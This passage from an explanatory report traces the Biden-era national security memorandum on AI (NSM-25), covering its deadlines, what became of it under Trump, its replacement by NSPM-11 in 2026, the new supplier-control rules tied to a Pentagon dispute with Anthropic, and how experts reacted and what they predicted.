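Officials had a reply to R Street's worry. On the October 23 call, one said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what policy and law allow, so clear prohibitions would "actually accelerate experimentation and adoption." Sullivan made the same argument the next day, saying that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that early safety standards had allowed trains to run faster. CSIS added the plausible explanation that officials will avoid a new tool if they fear breaking a rule they have never heard of, and that a written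 list of what is forbidden reassures them.

The argument is reasonable, though the officials supported it with a general observation and a historical analogy rather than an example of an agency that had held back. It also holds only where the rules are clear, and an intelligence officer who wants to use emotion recognition still has to guess what counts as "a lawful and justified reason."

This argument about speed does not address the main concern of Deeks and the civil liberties groups. They wanted someone outside the agencies to check that the rules were being followed, and faster adoption would give that person more to check.

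## What happened to the memorandum after it was signed

Sullivan had good reason to tell his audience to hurry, because Biden issued NSM-25 twelve days before the election of November 5, 2024, and 88 days before his term ended. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies. Only two of the deadlines given in days, at 30 and 45 days, fell before Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and both just required officials to form a group.

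### The deadlines

If Biden had signed on July 26, when the draft was due, every task with a limit of 150 days or less would have been due by December 23, 2024. Those tasks included classified testing of AI models by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department, and a State Department strategy on international norms. Even then, the 180-day tasks, including the departments' own guidance, had deadlines long enough to fall two days after he left office.

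The table shows the main tasks. Agencies may have finished tasks marked "not established" without announcing it. Most results were meant for the president, the national security adviser or other officials, and NSM-25 rarely required agencies to publish them.

| Due date | Task | Responsible | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None set | Speed up permits for AI data centers and their power supply | White House chief of staff's office | Work began before the release; Biden signed an infrastructure order on January 14, 2025 |
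| November 23, 2024 (30 days) | Set up a working group on buying AI | Defense Department, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Not established |
| December 8, 2024 (45 days) | Form a coordination group | Chief AI officers of eleven agencies | Not established |
| January 22, 2025 (90 days) | Recommend changes to intelligence priorities | NSC staff, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Shaw expected this before the inauguration; not confirmed |
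| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Develop tests for cyber and nuclear risks | NSA, Energy Department | Not established |
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Write a strategy on international AI norms | State Department | Not established |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | AISI | Buchanan described one such test in December 2024 |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Issue guidance on AI in national security systems | Heads of departments using such systems | Not established |
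| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | Report to the president on all tasks | Seven departments and agencies | Not established |
| April 17, 2026 (540 days) | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | White House science and pandemic offices, NSC staff | Not established |

### Work done before January 20

Buchanan described some early progress in an interview at CSIS on December 9, 2024, with 42 days of the term left. He said OpenAI had given AISI access to a system before its release a few days earlier. The memorandum required the institute only to pursue tests of two models, so it had probably met that requirement, although Buchanan described only one test.

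The energy task had the most visible result. Allen suggested that Buchanan would spend all of the remaining 42 days on it, and Buchanan replied, "I'm happy to say that." On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure. The timing and Buchanan's reply suggest that the order grew out of the task, though NSM-25 did not call for one.

Trump revoked the infrastructure order on July 23, 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code, but his administration had already adopted some of the order's approach. In Just Security's April 2025 podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's NSC, said that the Energy Department had just asked companies about putting data centers on 16 federal sites. The Biden administration had also wanted to use federal land but emphasized clean power, while the department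 now invited proposals for any kind of energy.

### The reviews of 2025

Trump's order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) revoked 78 actions, including Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25. Instead, Trump told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values." The adviser had 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to recommend which ones to rescind.

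Three days later, Trump ordered another review in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three aides, again including the national security adviser, had to examine all government actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that might hinder American dominance in AI. NSM-25 fell under both reviews because it was a Biden memorandum and Executive Order 14110 had called for it.

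Revoking the order did not cancel NSM-25, because subsection 4.8 of the order had only required aides to submit a proposal, and Biden then issued the memorandum on his own authority as president. The memorandum does, awkwardly, still rely on the revoked order for many of the definitions in section 7.

In the April 2025 podcast, host Brianna Rosen said the memorandum was "still in place for now." Geltzer agreed that its fate depended on the review and said observers would have to wait. The best evidence that it lasted beyond that spring is that Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026, which would probably have been unnecessary if it had already lapsed. NSM-25 was therefore in force for 88 days under Biden and 501 under Trump.

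There is less evidence about the Framework. It presumably remained in force too, since NSM-25 required agencies to have one, but the rules around it changed. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10, the civilian policy that the Framework was supposed to match, with M-25-21. In a memorandum on the NSC's organization, the White House (2025) also overrode the earlier rules under which the Deputies Committee reviewed the Framework. NSM-25 had allowed for both changes by referring to "successor" policies and processes. It is unclear whether Trump's deputies ever revised the Framework to match M-25-21.

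It is also unclear how closely agencies followed either document. Shaw pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of NSM-25 long before formally repealing it. The yearly waiver counts that departments were supposed to publish under the Framework would be a useful check, though a department that ignored the safeguards altogether would have no waivers to report. In June 2025, the Commerce Department changed the name of AISI, one of the memorandum's central institutions, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*.

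### The text of NSPM-11

When Trump rescinded NSM-25, all of its one-time deadlines had passed, the last one 49 days earlier. The rescission therefore mainly affected the memorandum's standing rules and yearly reports.

Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." Trump did not name the Framework or Biden's classified annex. The annex was almost certainly rescinded because it was part of NSM-25. The Framework probably was too, since it is the most obvious example of "associated guidance." The phrase might also cover departments' own guidance, but under section 3(e) agencies must update their policies once new central guidance is issued, which suggests that their existing rules stayed in place until then.

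Trump ordered replacements for both documents within 90 days, by September 3, 2026: a new classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, were to write the policy. If the Framework lapsed on June 5, the government again had no general AI rules for national security systems, as before October 2024, until that policy came out.

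Trump moved responsibility for testing to the security agencies. NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Department, AISI's parent. It required the Pentagon, working through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI within 120 days. NSM-25 had assigned AISI to look for dangers that a model might pose to the public, such as help with biological weapons. NSPM-11 focuses mainly on whether a system works reliably for the government and stays under its control.

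Voluntary testing before release, the idea behind AISI's charter, outlasted that charter in a separate executive order of June 2, 2026, which gave the leading role to an intelligence agency. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the order lets the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and set up a way for developers to submit them for government review.

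The list of prohibited uses became much shorter. NSPM-11 bars the national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." It has no counterpart to the Framework's rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions or its ban on inferring a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, and it has no category of high-impact uses with minimum safeguards. The surveillance clause, like some of Biden's bans, is weak because it forbids what was already illegal. The new governance policy could restore some of the missing rules, because Trump asked for it to be as consistent as possible with the civilian policies, "to the extent appropriate."

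The largest addition was a set of rules on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in NSPM-11. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to the White House within 30 days. These exceptions let companies keep their contracts, unlike the Framework's waivers, which excused agencies from safeguards.

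Oversight remains inside the executive branch. Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use within the law, and left reporting requirements to the forthcoming governance policy. NSPM-11 itself does not require the AI governance boards, yearly inventories or whistleblower protections that NSM-25 required. Like NSM-25, it creates no new report to Congress.

Much of the rest carried over in some form, including the push to adopt frontier models quickly, build computing facilities, hire technical staff and protect American AI from foreign theft. The international program shrank. Biden had asked the State Department for a strategy to spread norms based on safety and human rights, but Trump asked it to work with allies against threats from foreign AI.

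### The reasons and the dispute with Anthropic

The administration's explanation, given in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, is that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The phrase "ideological mandates" probably refers to provisions such as the one that listed discrimination and bias among the risks agencies had to manage.

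The complaint about vendors is hard to reconcile with the White House text of NSM-25. Section 4.1(e) called for procurement changes that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive. The fact sheet also lists as an achievement the agreements the Pentagon reached in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force that month, so it evidently did little to hinder those deals.

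Outside experts mostly traced the supplier rules to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits meant to keep its model Claude from being used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Jack Shanahan, the founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "absolutely no question" that the new directive came from this dispute, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The waiver clause may exist partly for Anthropic's benefit, since the NSA was reportedly still using the company's Claude Mythos model.

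Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government was more concerned about future disputes and its reliance on single suppliers than about winning the two lawsuits Anthropic had brought over the Pentagon's action. She and Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, said the effect would depend on how officials worded individual contracts.

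### Objections and expert views

Civil liberties advocates objected most to the loss of the Framework. EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. It also objected to the references to the privacy of "American citizens," since constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens. EPIC had criticized the Framework in 2024 for weak oversight, but its main complaint now was that nothing had replaced it. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

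Two former officials were less alarmed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents their separate assessments of the directive for the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found more continuity than change. He had helped write the earlier policies, so he had no obvious reason to favor their replacement, but he may have been inclined to see his own work in it. His main doubt was whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the directive required both speed and safeguards, but he wanted Congress to write the limits on domestic surveillance into law.

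Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption, while Klare saw the Trump administration becoming more cautious. The journal compared NSPM-11 with Biden's policy, whereas Klare compared it with Trump's hands-off approach of 2025, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. Klare also treated the demand for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance. That demand was new for Trump, but the Framework had required testing of high-impact systems since 2024.

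Horowitz's case for continuity is convincing on adoption, infrastructure and technical reliability. It is much weaker on protections for people outside the government, where NSPM-11 replaced detailed rules with a few general prohibitions and a promise of more guidance.

### How the predictions fared

In late 2024, few people claimed to know what Trump would do. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) left open whether he would rescind, replace or keep NSM-25. Buchanan was more confident, telling Allen there would be "far more continuity than not continuity" because the main ideas were not especially partisan. He expected disagreement mostly over AI in domestic agencies. He was right about much of the agenda, but the civilian rules changed less than he expected. Geltzer thought OMB's new memorandum kept many of the old safeguards, whereas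 Trump appears to have removed them in national security.

In January 2025, Shaw forecast what Trump would do with each provision of the memorandum. He correctly expected Trump to drop the language on bias, continue the work against foreign threats and build more energy capacity without the preference for clean power. He thought the voluntary testing provisions might survive because they put no obligations on companies. He was half right, as the testing continued but under another agency. He also warned that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole document than to remove individual provisions, and Trump did repeal it. Shaw could not have foreseen the supplier rules, because the dispute behind them began only in February 2026.

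### After June 2026

Two of the tasks due on September 3, 2026 bear directly on what replaced Biden's rules. One is the governance policy for national security systems, and the other is an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which Biden's officials left in place when they wrote the Framework. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes to the directive but not for a thorough rewrite. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

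Trump issued another directive, NSPM-12, which re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and formally put the NSA in charge of those systems' cybersecurity, according to the law firm Akin. The committee and OMB share responsibility for writing the policy that would replace the Framework.
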